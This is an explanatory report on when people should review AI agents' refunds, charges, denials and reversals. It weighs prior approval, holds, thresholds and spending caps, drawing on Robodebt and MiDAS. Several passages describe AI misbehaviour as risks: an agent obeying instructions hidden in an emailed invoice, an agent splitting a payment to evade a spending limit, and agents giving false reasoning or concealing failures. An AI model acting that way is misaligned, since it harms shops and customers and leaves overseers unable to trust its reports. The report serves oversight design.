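# Human review of refunds, payments and other value-changing decisions by AI agents

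## What a value-changing decision is and where review can enter

Human review of an AI agent's decision means that a person checks it, either before it takes effect or early enough afterwards to correct it. This has become a practical question for shops, banks and payment companies because they now let AI agents issue refunds, refuse claims and correct charges. Amazon's cloud division offers customer-service agents that process refunds, according to the payments trade publication PYMNTS (*AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds*, 2026). Crocs has an agent named Rivet that handles returns in the same chat in which it recommends shoes (PYMNTS, *Crocs Puts One AI Agent in Charge of Sales and Service*, 2026). The dispute is mostly over which decisions a person should review, and when. Some people want a person to approve every decision that moves money, some would limit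 human review to large or risky cases, and others would let the agent decide and have people check its work later.

### Agents and the decisions they make

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. A tool is a function in other software that the system can call, for example to look up an order, send an email or pay $40 to a card. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same definition.

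Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts tools by their effect on the world outside the model. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something. A refund normally uses all three. The agent reads the order record, compares the purchase date with the shop's return policy, and then calls the payment system. Without access to the payment system, the agent can still mislead an employee with wrong advice, but it cannot move money itself.

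Action tools are spreading quickly. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, counted 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of public servers (packages of tools) that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But downloaded tools may never be used, and the count excludes private tools, such as a retailer's connection to its own payment system. The numbers are therefore decent evidence that payment tools are becoming common, but weak evidence of how often agents make payments.

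Stein treats an agent's autonomy as a matter of how a company configures the system, separate from which tools the agent has. The same refund tool can run immediately at one company and wait for an employee to approve it at another.

A value-changing decision alters what someone owns, owes or is entitled to. Refunds and charges are the obvious cases. Account closures and denials also count. A denial moves no money, but a customer who is wrongly denied a $40 refund is $40 worse off.

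It is not always obvious whether a person or an AI agent made a decision. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that a human adviser at L'Oréal issues a discount code by typing a prompt to an AI tool, a job that used to take about 15 screens and 10 minutes. The adviser still makes the decision, and the software carries it out. Ben Griefer, president of the payments company Maverick Payments, makes a similar distinction for fraud checks in PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Get It Wrong, Who Takes the Call?* (2026). He says an agent that flags a suspicious transaction and passes it to a person adds speed without adding risk, while an agent that declines the transaction by itself has made a business decision for the company. The distinction is useful, but "without adding risk" seems too strong, because an employee who follows every flag is effectively letting the agent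 decide.

### Granting, refusing and reversing

Griefer also points out that an agent can turn away a legitimate customer or approve a fraudulent one. An agent handling refunds can make the same two mistakes, and people discover them in very different ways. Review gets more complicated when the agent can also make a reversal, which is a later decision that cancels or corrects an earlier one. Suppose a customer claims $40 for a lamp that arrived cracked.

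| Decision | What the agent does | Who loses if it is wrong | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Refunds the $40 | The shop | Nobody, unless the shop checks |
| Refusal | Rejects the claim | The customer | The customer, if they know what the policy allows |
| Reversal of a grant | Charges the $40 back to the card | The customer | The customer, perhaps weeks later on a statement |
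| Reversal of a refusal | Pays the $40 after all | The shop | Nobody, unless the shop checks |

A customer who receives $40 in error has little reason to report it. A shop that judges its agent by complaints will therefore hear about wrongful refusals but almost nothing about wrongful payments. If it tunes the agent to reduce complaints, the agent will probably pay too easily. Complaints also undercount wrongful refusals, since many people will drop a $40 claim rather than argue.

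Reversing a decision to fix a mistake still changes what somebody owns, and it affects someone who has already been relying on the first decision. A customer who was refunded $40 for a lamp on Monday may have spent the money by Thursday. The agent may also be wrong the second time. If it charges the customer's card because a warehouse scan is missing, but the warehouse forgot to scan the lamp, then the refund was right and the correction is the mistake. A rule that requires human review of refunds but not of corrections would miss this case.

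### One refund from request to settlement

Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month, 9,700 for about $40 each and 300 for more than $250 each. The small requests total roughly $388,000 a month. The large ones total at least $75,000, and would have to average nearly $1,300 to match the small ones. Reviewing the 300 large requests can catch a single expensive mistake, but the shop has to look at the 9,700 small ones to catch a small mistake repeated thousands of times.

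The customer with the cracked lamp writes to the shop and attaches a photograph. The agent finds the order, reads the delivery record and checks the claim against the return policy. It decides to pay, tells the customer, and instructs the payment processor, the firm that handles the shop's card transactions. The processor passes the refund through the card network to the customer's bank, which credits the account, often some days later. Settlement is when the money has finished moving between these institutions.

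The earliest point for human review is before the decision. The agent only gathers the order, the photograph and the relevant policy clause, and an employee reads them and decides. This approach takes the most labor.

A person can also review the decision after the agent has made it but before the money moves. The agent drafts the refund, and an employee releases or rejects it. Both arrangements are forms of prior approval, meaning that a person must agree before the decision takes effect, but here the employee judges an answer the agent has already reached instead of working one out from the case file. Telling the customer about the refund and paying it are separate steps, so if the agent has already written "your refund is on its way", an employee who rejects the payment to correct an error also breaks a promise to the customer.

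Some shops might prefer a hold. The agent decides and tells the customer, but the shop's software waits for a fixed time, say a day, before it sends the instruction to the processor. An employee can stop the payment during that time. If no one does, it goes out, whereas under prior approval the customer would wait until someone acted. A hold therefore keeps refunds moving when the staff are busy, but it also lets through any that no one has reviewed.

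After-the-fact review happens later still, when a person checks all cases or a sample of them after the decisions have taken effect. This may be too late for the lamp refund, because the shop would have to reverse the payment to get its $40 back, and not every payment is easy to undo. But the shop can learn from a sample whether its agent keeps making the same mistake, such as accepting photographs that customers have copied from the internet, and fix the instructions before next month's requests arrive.

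Finally, the customer can appeal by asking for a person to review the decision. The shop spends nothing on appeals until a customer makes one, and an appeal brings in the person who knows most about the lamp. But customers appeal only refusals and partial refunds they think are too small, so a shop that relies on appeals alone has no check on overpayment.

The agent may also hand a case to a person itself, because the evidence conflicts or a rule requires it. This is called escalation. In machine review, a company replaces the human reviewer with a second AI system or classifier that allows or blocks the agent's action. Machine review is possible at most of the points where a person could review.

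Refusals do not fit this sequence well. When the agent rejects the lamp claim, it never calls the payment system, so there is no instruction to release and no payment to hold. Any prior approval has to happen before the agent sends its answer. The payment call is the natural place to attach a check because it is a single, well-marked step in the software, but a shop that attaches its only check there will review grants but not refusals, however large the claim.

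### The older rule that one person may not do everything

Long before AI, businesses split the work of paying among several people because anyone with full control of a payment might make a mistake or steal. Accountants call this separation of duties. One employee requests a payment, another approves it, and a third keeps the books, which the company later checks against its bank statement. The best-known form is the rule that whoever prepares a payment may not release it, which banks often call the "maker-checker" or "four-eyes" principle.

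The rule guards against honest mistakes because the second person has not already decided that the invoice is right. It also makes fraud harder. An employee who can both add suppliers to the company's list and pay their invoices can invent a supplier and collect the money. If the company gives those powers to different people, the employee needs an accomplice to do this.

Using agents makes this arrangement harder to maintain because it is convenient to give one agent access to everything. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) argues that in corporate finance, an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments puts controls built up over decades under a single identity. It treats the agent's authority as a greater danger than its tendency to make things up. The shop's refund agent has the same problem on a small scale. It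 reads the claim, judges it, marks the lamp as returned in the shop's records and sends the money. An auditor will find that the payment matches the records, but the same agent produced both. If the agent is also allowed to reverse its own refunds, it is checking its own work with no one else involved.

One remedy is to let the agent prepare a transaction and have a person release it. Another is to split the work between two agents with separate permissions, which satisfies the letter of the old rule but perhaps little more. The rule depends on the checker's mistakes being at least somewhat independent of the preparer's. Stein notes that many agents run on the same underlying models, so a fault in one widely used model reaches every agent built on it. Two agents that share a model may therefore miss the same errors, even with separate logins.

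The older controls also don't specify how many refunds a second person should review. They fit supplier payments and payroll best, where a second signature costs little compared with the sum at stake. Shops have commonly let cashiers refund small amounts alone and had them call a supervisor for large ones.

### How much review agents had in early 2026

The broadest measurement of how companies supervise agents is a study Anthropic published in February 2026. Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public API, the service through which other companies build products on Claude, and had Claude label each call in context. By those labels, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible.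 Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

These numbers may be reassuring for low-stakes work, but the figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labeled a call as involving a person when none was involved. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of involvement as an upper bound. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer's own software may hold an action for an employee after Anthropic can no longer see it. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%).

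The bigger difficulty for anyone interested in refunds is that Anthropic could look only at individual tool calls here and could not group them into whole tasks. Each call is one step. If an agent made nine calls to read records and check policy and a tenth to pay, payments would be a tenth of its calls even if every task ended with a payment. A small share of irreversible calls is therefore weak evidence of the share of irreversible outcomes. The sample also leans toward jobs with many steps. Software engineering made up nearly half of it, while customer service, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

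When the calls did involve money, Anthropic could not tell whether it was real. One group of calls involved agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10 and a risk score of only 2.2. Those trades may never have been executed, and some of the activity may have been testing. All the calls came from one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026.

Anthropic has since analyzed about 400,000 interactive sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026, but these data concern coding and help little with refunds. In August 2026 the company announced, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that machine review would replace user approval of each action as the default on several plans. For coding at least, the 73% figure probably describes a way of working that is already in decline.

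## The case for a person's approval before every such decision

Some people want a human to approve every refund, charge, denial and reversal before it takes effect, whatever the amount. They think money is different from code. Programmers may be content to let a second AI system approve an agent's next step, since they can usually undo a bad edit.

The case for requiring a person's approval before every such decision rests on four claims. A company that refuses someone's claim owes that person a decision-maker who can answer for the refusal. Agents fail in ways the companies running them do not foresee. One faulty rule can hurt thousands of people before anyone notices. And an agent that can read email, place orders and make payments does alone what businesses used to split among several employees. The first claim would hold even if agents rarely made mistakes, but the other three weaken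 as agents improve or companies add other controls.

### A decision-maker who can answer

Suppose the shop refuses the $40 claim for the cracked lamp. The customer can reasonably want the actual reason and a chance to mention facts the shop missed, such as a courier who dropped the box. They may also want somebody to face consequences if the refusal was careless. An employee can, in principle, meet these demands. An agent can write a reason and can sometimes change its answer, but it has no job to lose. The reason it writes may also not be the real one, so the customer could be disputing an explanation that had nothing to do with the refusal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures.

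When a person must approve each decision, someone looks at every claim, including those of customers who would never appeal. Without prior approval, the company can still answer for the agent's decisions. It chose the agent and wrote the returns policy, and it can apologize and pay. That seems enough for compensation. But in practice, the employee who answers for the company did not see the claim before it was decided, and opens the file only because the customer complained.

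The argument is strong for refusals, charges and account closures, where somebody loses and may want to know why, but weak for granted requests, because a customer who promptly gets $40 back has no complaint to answer. It also depends on the employee really making the decision. Someone who approves 200 refusals an hour has 18 seconds for each and could not explain many of them afterwards, yet the shop can now blame that employee for any that were wrong. How many mistakes reviewers catch and whether the law gives the customer a right to a human decision are separate questions.

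### Failures that nobody listed in advance

Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, doubts that thorough testing is enough for a shop to then let its agent run on its own. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent is useful because it works out its own steps, so its developer cannot list in advance every sequence of actions or every way a sequence might go wrong. Testing many-step behavior also costs much more than testing single answers, and they think most companies that deploy agents cannot afford to do it reliably. Since checking finished outputs misses errors too, they conclude that a person has to judge the agent's actions while it is working.

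An AI agent handling a refund may call a real tool with the wrong values, such as refunding $400 instead of $40. It may also misreport what a tool returned, for example by telling an employee that a lamp is in stock when the warehouse record doesn't show that. An employee who approves payments would probably notice the $400, but would miss the false claim about the lamp unless they opened the warehouse record. An approval screen that shows only the agent's summary therefore offers little protection against misreported results.

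An earlier paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), argues more broadly that risks to people grow as people hand over control. It ranks AI systems on five levels and compares the benefits and risks at each level for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between branches of a program, then how to use a tool, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. In one of the paper's examples, an agent given access to a bank account so that it can shop for its owner could also empty the account.

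Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the highest level of autonomy. A typical refund agent sits one level below, because people still decide which tools exist while the system decides which to use, when and how. Mitchell and colleagues favor "semi-autonomous" systems of this general kind, provided that people keep meaningful control, and they do not ask for approval of each action. Someone who wants a person to approve every refund can borrow their premise that risk rises as people give a system more control, but must also show that a $40 refund is risky enough to justify the labor.

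The 2025 paper does not provide that argument. It is a conceptual analysis of product descriptions, industry surveys, news stories and earlier research, and it does not measure how often agents fail at each level. Some of it is also out of date. It reported in early 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that buy things on their own, but Stein's count suggests that payment tools were becoming common within a year.

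The best-known example cited by supporters of human approval is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but officers checked other warning systems and found that the alarm was false. This is a good argument for having a person check before an irreversible catastrophe, but a poor guide to handling 10,000 refund requests a month. The officers had every reason to concentrate on a single extraordinary alarm and had independent instruments to check it against, while a clerk reviewing the 400th refund request of the week has neither advantage.

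Agents might also improve until approval is unnecessary, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that some failures come from flexibility itself, since a system that serves people with conflicting needs will sometimes serve one of them badly. That is plausible for refunds, where the shop and the customer want different things. They also cite a finding that training models to reason better made them invent more tool information. That finding may not hold for newer models, and a company can test for it directly, so it is weak support for a permanent rule.

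### Robodebt

Firmer evidence supports the fear that one bad rule will affect thousands of people, though that evidence comes from governments and older software.

In 2015, Australia began a program, popularly known as Robodebt, that raised debts against people who had received welfare payments. The welfare agency had long compared the income recipients reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax records. Before Robodebt, a mismatch gave agency staff a reason to investigate, for example by asking the recipient's employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch. If the recipient did not supply payslips, which might be years old, the software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average. The government stopped using this method in November 2019.

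Averaging a year's income across fortnights gives the wrong figures for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The year's income is A$20,800, an average of A$800 over 26 fortnights. If the tax record does not show when the job ended, the software treats the student as having failed to report A$800 in every fortnight on benefits.

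When the Federal Court of Australia approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. It refunded the money and paid A$112 million more under the settlement. An ordinary error rate is hard to state because every debt based on averaging alone was wrong in the sense that it had no legal basis, but some of these people had probably received more than they should have.

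Employees used to look for the payslips, and Robodebt removed that review. But the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, described a failure that went well beyond the loss of that check. Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging income would need a change in the law. As early as 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual appeals that an average could not prove a debt. The government accepted those rulings for the people who had appealed and kept using the method against everyone else.

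So people did review Robodebt, and some of them found the fault. A clerk told to apply the average would have produced the same kind of unlawful debts, but far fewer of them, and supporters of prior approval can fairly say that this matters a great deal. When employees must apply a bad rule by hand, the harm builds slowly enough for a tribunal to intervene.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared benefit claims with employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two did not match. If the claimant did not reply within about ten days, or gave an answer the software treated as an admission, it could find the claimant guilty of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits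 ended. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone in August 2015 and later reviewed the old cases. Its results, which it released in 2017, allow a rough comparison of decisions with and without a person:

| How the agency decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings, approximately |
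|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

Michigan refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to a further $20 million settlement with people whom the agency had wrongly accused.

The error rate was about half as high when employees were involved. Of the figures in either case, this one best supports human approval, but the comparison was not controlled, and the cases that reached employees may have been easier or harder than the rest. Employees still took part in more than 22,000 fraud findings, and nearly half of those were wrong. They started from cases the software had already flagged, and a person who begins with an accusation of fraud and a missing reply may not look for an innocent explanation. A rule that only requires an employee's involvement could therefore leave thousands of false accusations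 in place.

### What carries over to AI agents

Both systems applied fixed rules that people had written, unlike today's AI agents. They could not read a letter from the student explaining that the job had ended, or choose to look up the employer's payroll dates. A current agent with access to those records might well notice the gap and ask about it, so 85% does not predict how often agents will be wrong.

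An AI agent can repeat one mistake across thousands of requests before anyone notices. Suppose a shop that receives 10,000 refund requests a month tells its agent to refuse any claim for which the warehouse has no return scan, and then a scanner breaks. The agent will keep applying that instruction to every customer. If the fault takes six weeks to surface, it could affect about 15,000 requests. An employee who approved the refusals would likely see dozens of missing scans in a morning and call the warehouse.

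Agents may make some faults harder to find than they were in Australia. A lawyer could read the averaging rule and reject it, but an agent's behavior comes partly from a model whose workings nobody has written down as rules. Mitchell and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that language models can give different results in similar cases. The shop might refuse one broken lamp and refund the next, and complaints caused by the same fault would then look unrelated.

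Both governments also put the burden of proof on the person with less information and treated silence as evidence. An agent can do the same if its instructions tell it to close a claim when the customer does not answer a message within three days. Requiring a person to approve the closure would help only if that person's job includes asking whether the customer saw the message.

Robodebt and MiDAS both took money from people. If an employee had delayed a false debt by a month, the student would have been better off. The two cases are therefore strong evidence for human approval of charges, fraud findings and reversals of earlier payments, but almost no evidence for human approval of refunds that customers have asked for.

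### One agent with email, purchasing and payments

An agent with full access also defeats the separation of duties. A small firm's agent might read email, order supplies and pay invoices. A fraudster could email an invoice for printer toner and hide a message in it for the agent, claiming that the manager has already approved it. If the agent then creates a matching order and pays, the order, invoice and payment all agree, so the firm finds nothing wrong when it compares its records as usual.

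In their 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of attack, in which an outsider gives the agent instructions, hijacking. They add that an agent with a human user's access can use stored card details without triggering any warning, because its actions look like the user's own. Prior approval restores the second signature. It works best if the agent cannot pay without the employee, for example because only the employee's login can release money. An instruction to ask first is weaker, since the hidden line in the invoice can override it.

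It also matters who gives the approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend role separation, meaning that the person overseeing the agent should not benefit when its output goes through. A refund clerk whose bonus depends on closing 300 cases a day has a reason to approve whatever the agent proposes. A manager whose budget improves with each refusal has a reason to approve any refusal it proposes.

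Microsoft has tried to address the same danger through the model's own behavior. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on September 14, 2026 for its own MAI models, puts human control ahead of autonomy. According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, models would have to stay within the bounds operators set and could not expand their own goals. They would also have to show their reasoning and accept correction or shutdown by authorized people. Text from web pages and other outside content could not change the core rules, a restriction meant to stop attacks like the toner invoice. If a model handed work to another agent, that agent would have to follow limits at least as strict.

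Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Suppose a shop lets its agent pay up to $50 without approval, and a customer has a valid claim for $90. The agent could get around the limit by sending two payments of $45. Under the draft, it should instead stop and leave the customer unpaid until a person acts. A shop that requires approval for every payment also needs its agent to follow this rule, because an agent that works around rules could try to bypass the approval step too.

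The code gives some support to human control but rather little to approval of every decision. An operator could permit a model to refund any amount, and the model would then be acting within its bounds. It is also too early to say how well models will follow the code. Gibson reports that Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and intends the revised version to guide model development from 2027. A payment system that requires an employee's login to move money works whether or not models follow the code.

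### Cost, delay and people waiting for money

Having an employee approve every request is expensive, though for the shop in this example it costs less than critics might assume. At three minutes each, 10,000 requests take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs. If labor costs $25 an hour, each approval costs $1.25. For a $40 refund, the review pays for itself if it stops a wrongful payment in about 3% of cases. For a $5 credit, it would have to stop one in four, and few shops would keep an agent that made so many mistakes. Three minutes may also be too little time to open the photograph and the delivery record, and taking six minutes would double the cost.

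A supporter can answer that the shop is counting only its own money. A customer wrongly refused $40 bears a loss that never appears in the shop's accounts, and it is useful for employees to prevent that. This is a fair argument for reviewing refusals, but not for requiring approval of every small credit, where the worst likely outcome is that the shop gives away $5.

Delay is the more serious objection, because the people who wait often have valid claims. Suppose 95 of every 100 refund requests are valid and approval adds two days. The shop then delays 95 valid refunds to catch five invalid ones. The wait is an annoyance for someone returning a lamp, but someone who needs a wrongly charged $600 back before the rent is due may face a late fee or an overdraft. A weekend or a busy season can turn two days into a week, and customers also wait longer if the shop hires too few reviewers.

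Requiring approval for every decision also affects the employees who give it. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after approving one routine request after another. They also argue that overseeing an agent gradually wears down the skills that oversight needs. If they are right, a rule that sends every $40 refund to a person could make that person worse at spotting a fraudulent one. They therefore treat an expert's attention as scarce. They would define what an agent may do without approval, let software check anything that needs no judgment, and stop the agent for explicit verification before a consequential step. They would also let people review related actions as a batch.

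Reviewing decisions in batches might make a version of the strict rule workable. An employee could see 40 lamp refunds on one screen, notice that six share the same photograph, and approve the other 34. A person would then have approved each payment, though it is debatable whether they would have considered each one. Batch review would suit shops better than fraud investigators, who need to know the details of each person's circumstances.

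A narrower rule avoids most of the harm from delay. The shop could let its agent pay valid-looking claims at once, but require a person's approval before the agent refuses a claim, charges a card, closes an account or takes back an earlier refund. Most of the waiting then falls on the party that wants to take or keep the money. However, a customer whose claim is heading for refusal still waits for an answer, and customers who learn that the agent pays easily may send more false claims. The shop also no longer has a person checking for wrongful payments before they go out. But the rule would have required a person to approve every debt in the Australian case and every fraud finding in the Michigan case, without delaying anyone's refund.

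## The case for review above a threshold

Most shops wouldn't pay an employee to check a $5 credit, but would want someone to review an agent's $5,000 payment to a stranger. The usual compromise is to set a threshold, so that the agent settles routine cases alone and passes the rest to a person. Most official guidance on AI agents supports this approach, as do several large companies that sell agent software. They would escalate a decision if the amount is large, the action is hard to undo, the subject is sensitive or the agent is unsure.

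The shop with 10,000 refund requests a month could let its agent pay refunds of up to $250 and send only the 300 larger requests to an employee. That is a sensible start, but the shop needs a reason for choosing $250, and a threshold based only on amount misses some of the worst mistakes.

### What official guidance and agent platforms recommend

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now at version 1.5, is unusually detailed guidance for companies that deploy agents, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. It recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, such as those that may create a legal liability, and for irreversible actions. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, such as by opening a database outside its job, and at any limit that users set for themselves, such as a maximum price for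 purchases.

IMDA is less clear about small payments. It gives "making payments" as an example of an irreversible action, which would require a person to review even a $5 credit. But it also describes a common arrangement in which an agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. It does not explain how a company should choose the amount.

If nobody is available to approve an action, the software should block it by default. It should do the same if the agent attempts something new for which the company has no approval policy. When a large refund is blocked, the customer waits. When a refusal is blocked, the claim should stay open, though a careless programmer could easily build a system that closes it.

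One IMDA case study comes from Dayos, a Singapore company whose agent handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent completes about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

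Dayos saves $121,000 a year in software licenses, but IMDA gives no error rates for any of the three groups, so the case is stronger evidence that a company can sort decisions this way than that doing so prevents mistakes. Dayos also treats access requests as fully reversible, which looks doubtful. If the agent gives the wrong person access to the payroll files, that person will still know any salaries they saw after the access is revoked.

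Singapore may revise its advice soon. The government was reviewing its safeguards in October (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). A month later it was still developing standards with companies, regulators and international partners (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

Agent platforms make similar distinctions. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser, asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back to a person, who can correct the details first. LangChain, a software library for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each tool call. Editing is useful for refunds because a reviewer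 may need to change a mistaken $400 payment to $40 rather than reject it. Microsoft has told the US government's standards agency that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a handbook for engineers, Roitman (2026) condenses the position into one rule. An agent should escalate to a person if its estimated chance of success is below a set level, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds the agent's autonomous spending limit. Even a $5 action goes to a person if nobody can undo it. The rule is easy to program, but Roitman leaves the company to choose the confidence level, the list and the limit.

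### Working out the amount

A review is worth its cost if the loss it prevents is, on average, larger than the cost. Let *p* be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, and *q* the catch rate, meaning the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer stops. Let *L* be the amount at stake, *r* the share of it that the company could recover later anyway, and *c* the cost of one review. Prior approval then pays when

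*p* × *q* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > *c*

For a single refund, the agent is wrong with probability *p*, and the reviewer notices with probability *q*. Stopping the payment saves *L*, but the company would have recovered part of that without a review, so the review gets credit only for *L* × (1 − *r*). Multiplying these together gives the expected saving. Rearranging gives the amount at which a review just pays for itself:

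threshold = *c* ÷ [*p* × *q* × (1 − *r*)]

Suppose the agent is wrong in 2% of cases, reviewers catch 80% of its errors, and the shop can't recover any of the money it loses to the rest. If a review costs $4, or nearly ten minutes of work at $25 an hour, the threshold is $4 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8), or $250. Changing any one of these assumptions can change the threshold a lot.

| Assumption changed | Threshold |
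|---|---|
| None | $250 |
| The agent errs in 1% of cases instead of 2% | $500 |
| The shop can recover half of a wrong payment | $500 |
| A review costs $1.25 instead of $4 | $78 |
| Reviewers catch 13.6% of errors instead of 80% | About $1,470 |

Supporters of thresholds often want a company to raise the threshold as an agent proves reliable. In the second row, halving the error rate doubles the threshold. But the shop has to know the error rate, including for refunds below the threshold, so it must still check a sample of those.

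In the last row, reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, a rate that research on human reviewers suggests is possible, and the formula raises the shop's review threshold from $250 to $1,470. The agent is no safer with the refunds that would then go unreviewed. On a $1,000 refund, the expected loss from error is $20. A $4 review saves $16 of that if the reviewer catches 80% of errors, but only $2.72 if the reviewer catches 13.6%, so in the second case the shop does better to skip the review and bear the $20. It would do better still to improve the review, or to take $1,000 refunds away from the agent until the review improves. A company that raises its threshold because its reviewers are poor is accepting more risk, and should not present the change as a sign of trust in the agent.

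Under this formula, the rule for escalating a refund should depend on the chance of error as well as the amount. The 2% error rate is an average over easy and hard cases. If a customer's photograph shows a different lamp from the one in the order, the agent's chance of error may be 30%, and reviewing that $40 refund saves $9.60 on average. If a courier has already admitted to breaking a $400 lamp, the chance of error may be 0.5%, and a review saves $1.60 on average. A shop that could trust the agent's estimate for each case would escalate the $40 refund and pay the $400 one without review.

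*Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that an agent should act alone only if its confidence exceeds 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the loss from a wrong decision. This assumes that the reviewer is always right and the loss cannot be recovered. If a review costs $4, the threshold is 90% for a $40 refund and 98.4% for a $250 one. The paper also proves that expected cost rises as the agent's actual cutoff moves further from this threshold. It proposes measuring that cutoff as the accuracy at which the agent escalates half the time, then comparing it with the threshold. An agent that starts to escalate $40 refunds only when its accuracy falls below 70% is acting alone too often, even if it has been told to be careful.

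The basic formula omits two costs. The first is that reviewers sometimes block correct refunds. If they block 1% of these, and each mistake costs $30 in follow-up work and lost goodwill, a review effectively costs about 30 cents more and the threshold rises to about $268. The second, larger cost is the customer's loss when a refund is wrongly refused. *L* has to include this loss, or the shop would have little reason under the formula to review refusals of any amount.

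### Cases that an amount misses

If refunds above $250 need review, a customer who wants $600 can avoid it by sending three claims for $200. To catch this, the shop can apply the threshold to the total refunded to a customer, card or delivery address over a period such as 90 days. This catches careless claimants, but a group with many accounts and addresses can still get through, and honest customers who buy a lot will also reach the limit. Some people who know the limit will claim $249. Reviewing a few small refunds at random makes that riskier.

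An agent can do harm without moving money, for example by closing an account that holds ten years of receipts or by telling a credit bureau that a customer failed to pay. A threshold based on amount would not send these actions to review. An approval list like Roitman's covers the most serious of them, but a company may not want a person to approve every mildly irreversible step.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a cumulative limit on the actions of military AI agents. Developers give each action a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for reading a database and 1 for transmitting an authorization to release a weapon. Software keeps a running total of the scores. When the total reaches an "irreversibility budget", which the commander sets for each mission, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it to continue.

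A shop could give each account closure a score of 0.5 and set a daily budget of 5, so the agent would have to stop after ten closures. This would limit the damage from a fault that could otherwise close hundreds of accounts, but it would not protect the first ten customers, who may lose as much as the next ten would have. The budget is therefore best used for moderately serious actions, with prior approval for actions so serious that a single mistake matters.

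The most expensive failure involves no dishonesty. Suppose the payment processor becomes slow to confirm refunds, and the agent sends each one again when no confirmation arrives. Over a month, 9,700 customers receive $80 instead of $40. The duplicate payments total $388,000, and none triggers an escalation because each is far below the $250 threshold.

The formula doesn't account for this because it uses an average. At a 2% error rate, the small refunds lose about $7,760 a month. Reviewing all of them would cost $38,800 and save around $6,200, so the shop is right not to do it. But this calculation assumes that mistakes happen independently. When one fault makes every payment wrong, the average from earlier months is a very poor guide to the loss.

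### A cap on the total

An aggregate cap limits the total value or number of an agent's decisions in a period, whatever the size of each. The shop normally pays about $13,000 a day in small refunds. Suppose it sets a cap of $16,000 a day, and the double payments would otherwise raise the daily total to nearly $26,000. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, the agent reaches the cap after about 15 hours. By then it has overpaid about $8,000, compared with $388,000 if the fault had run for the month.

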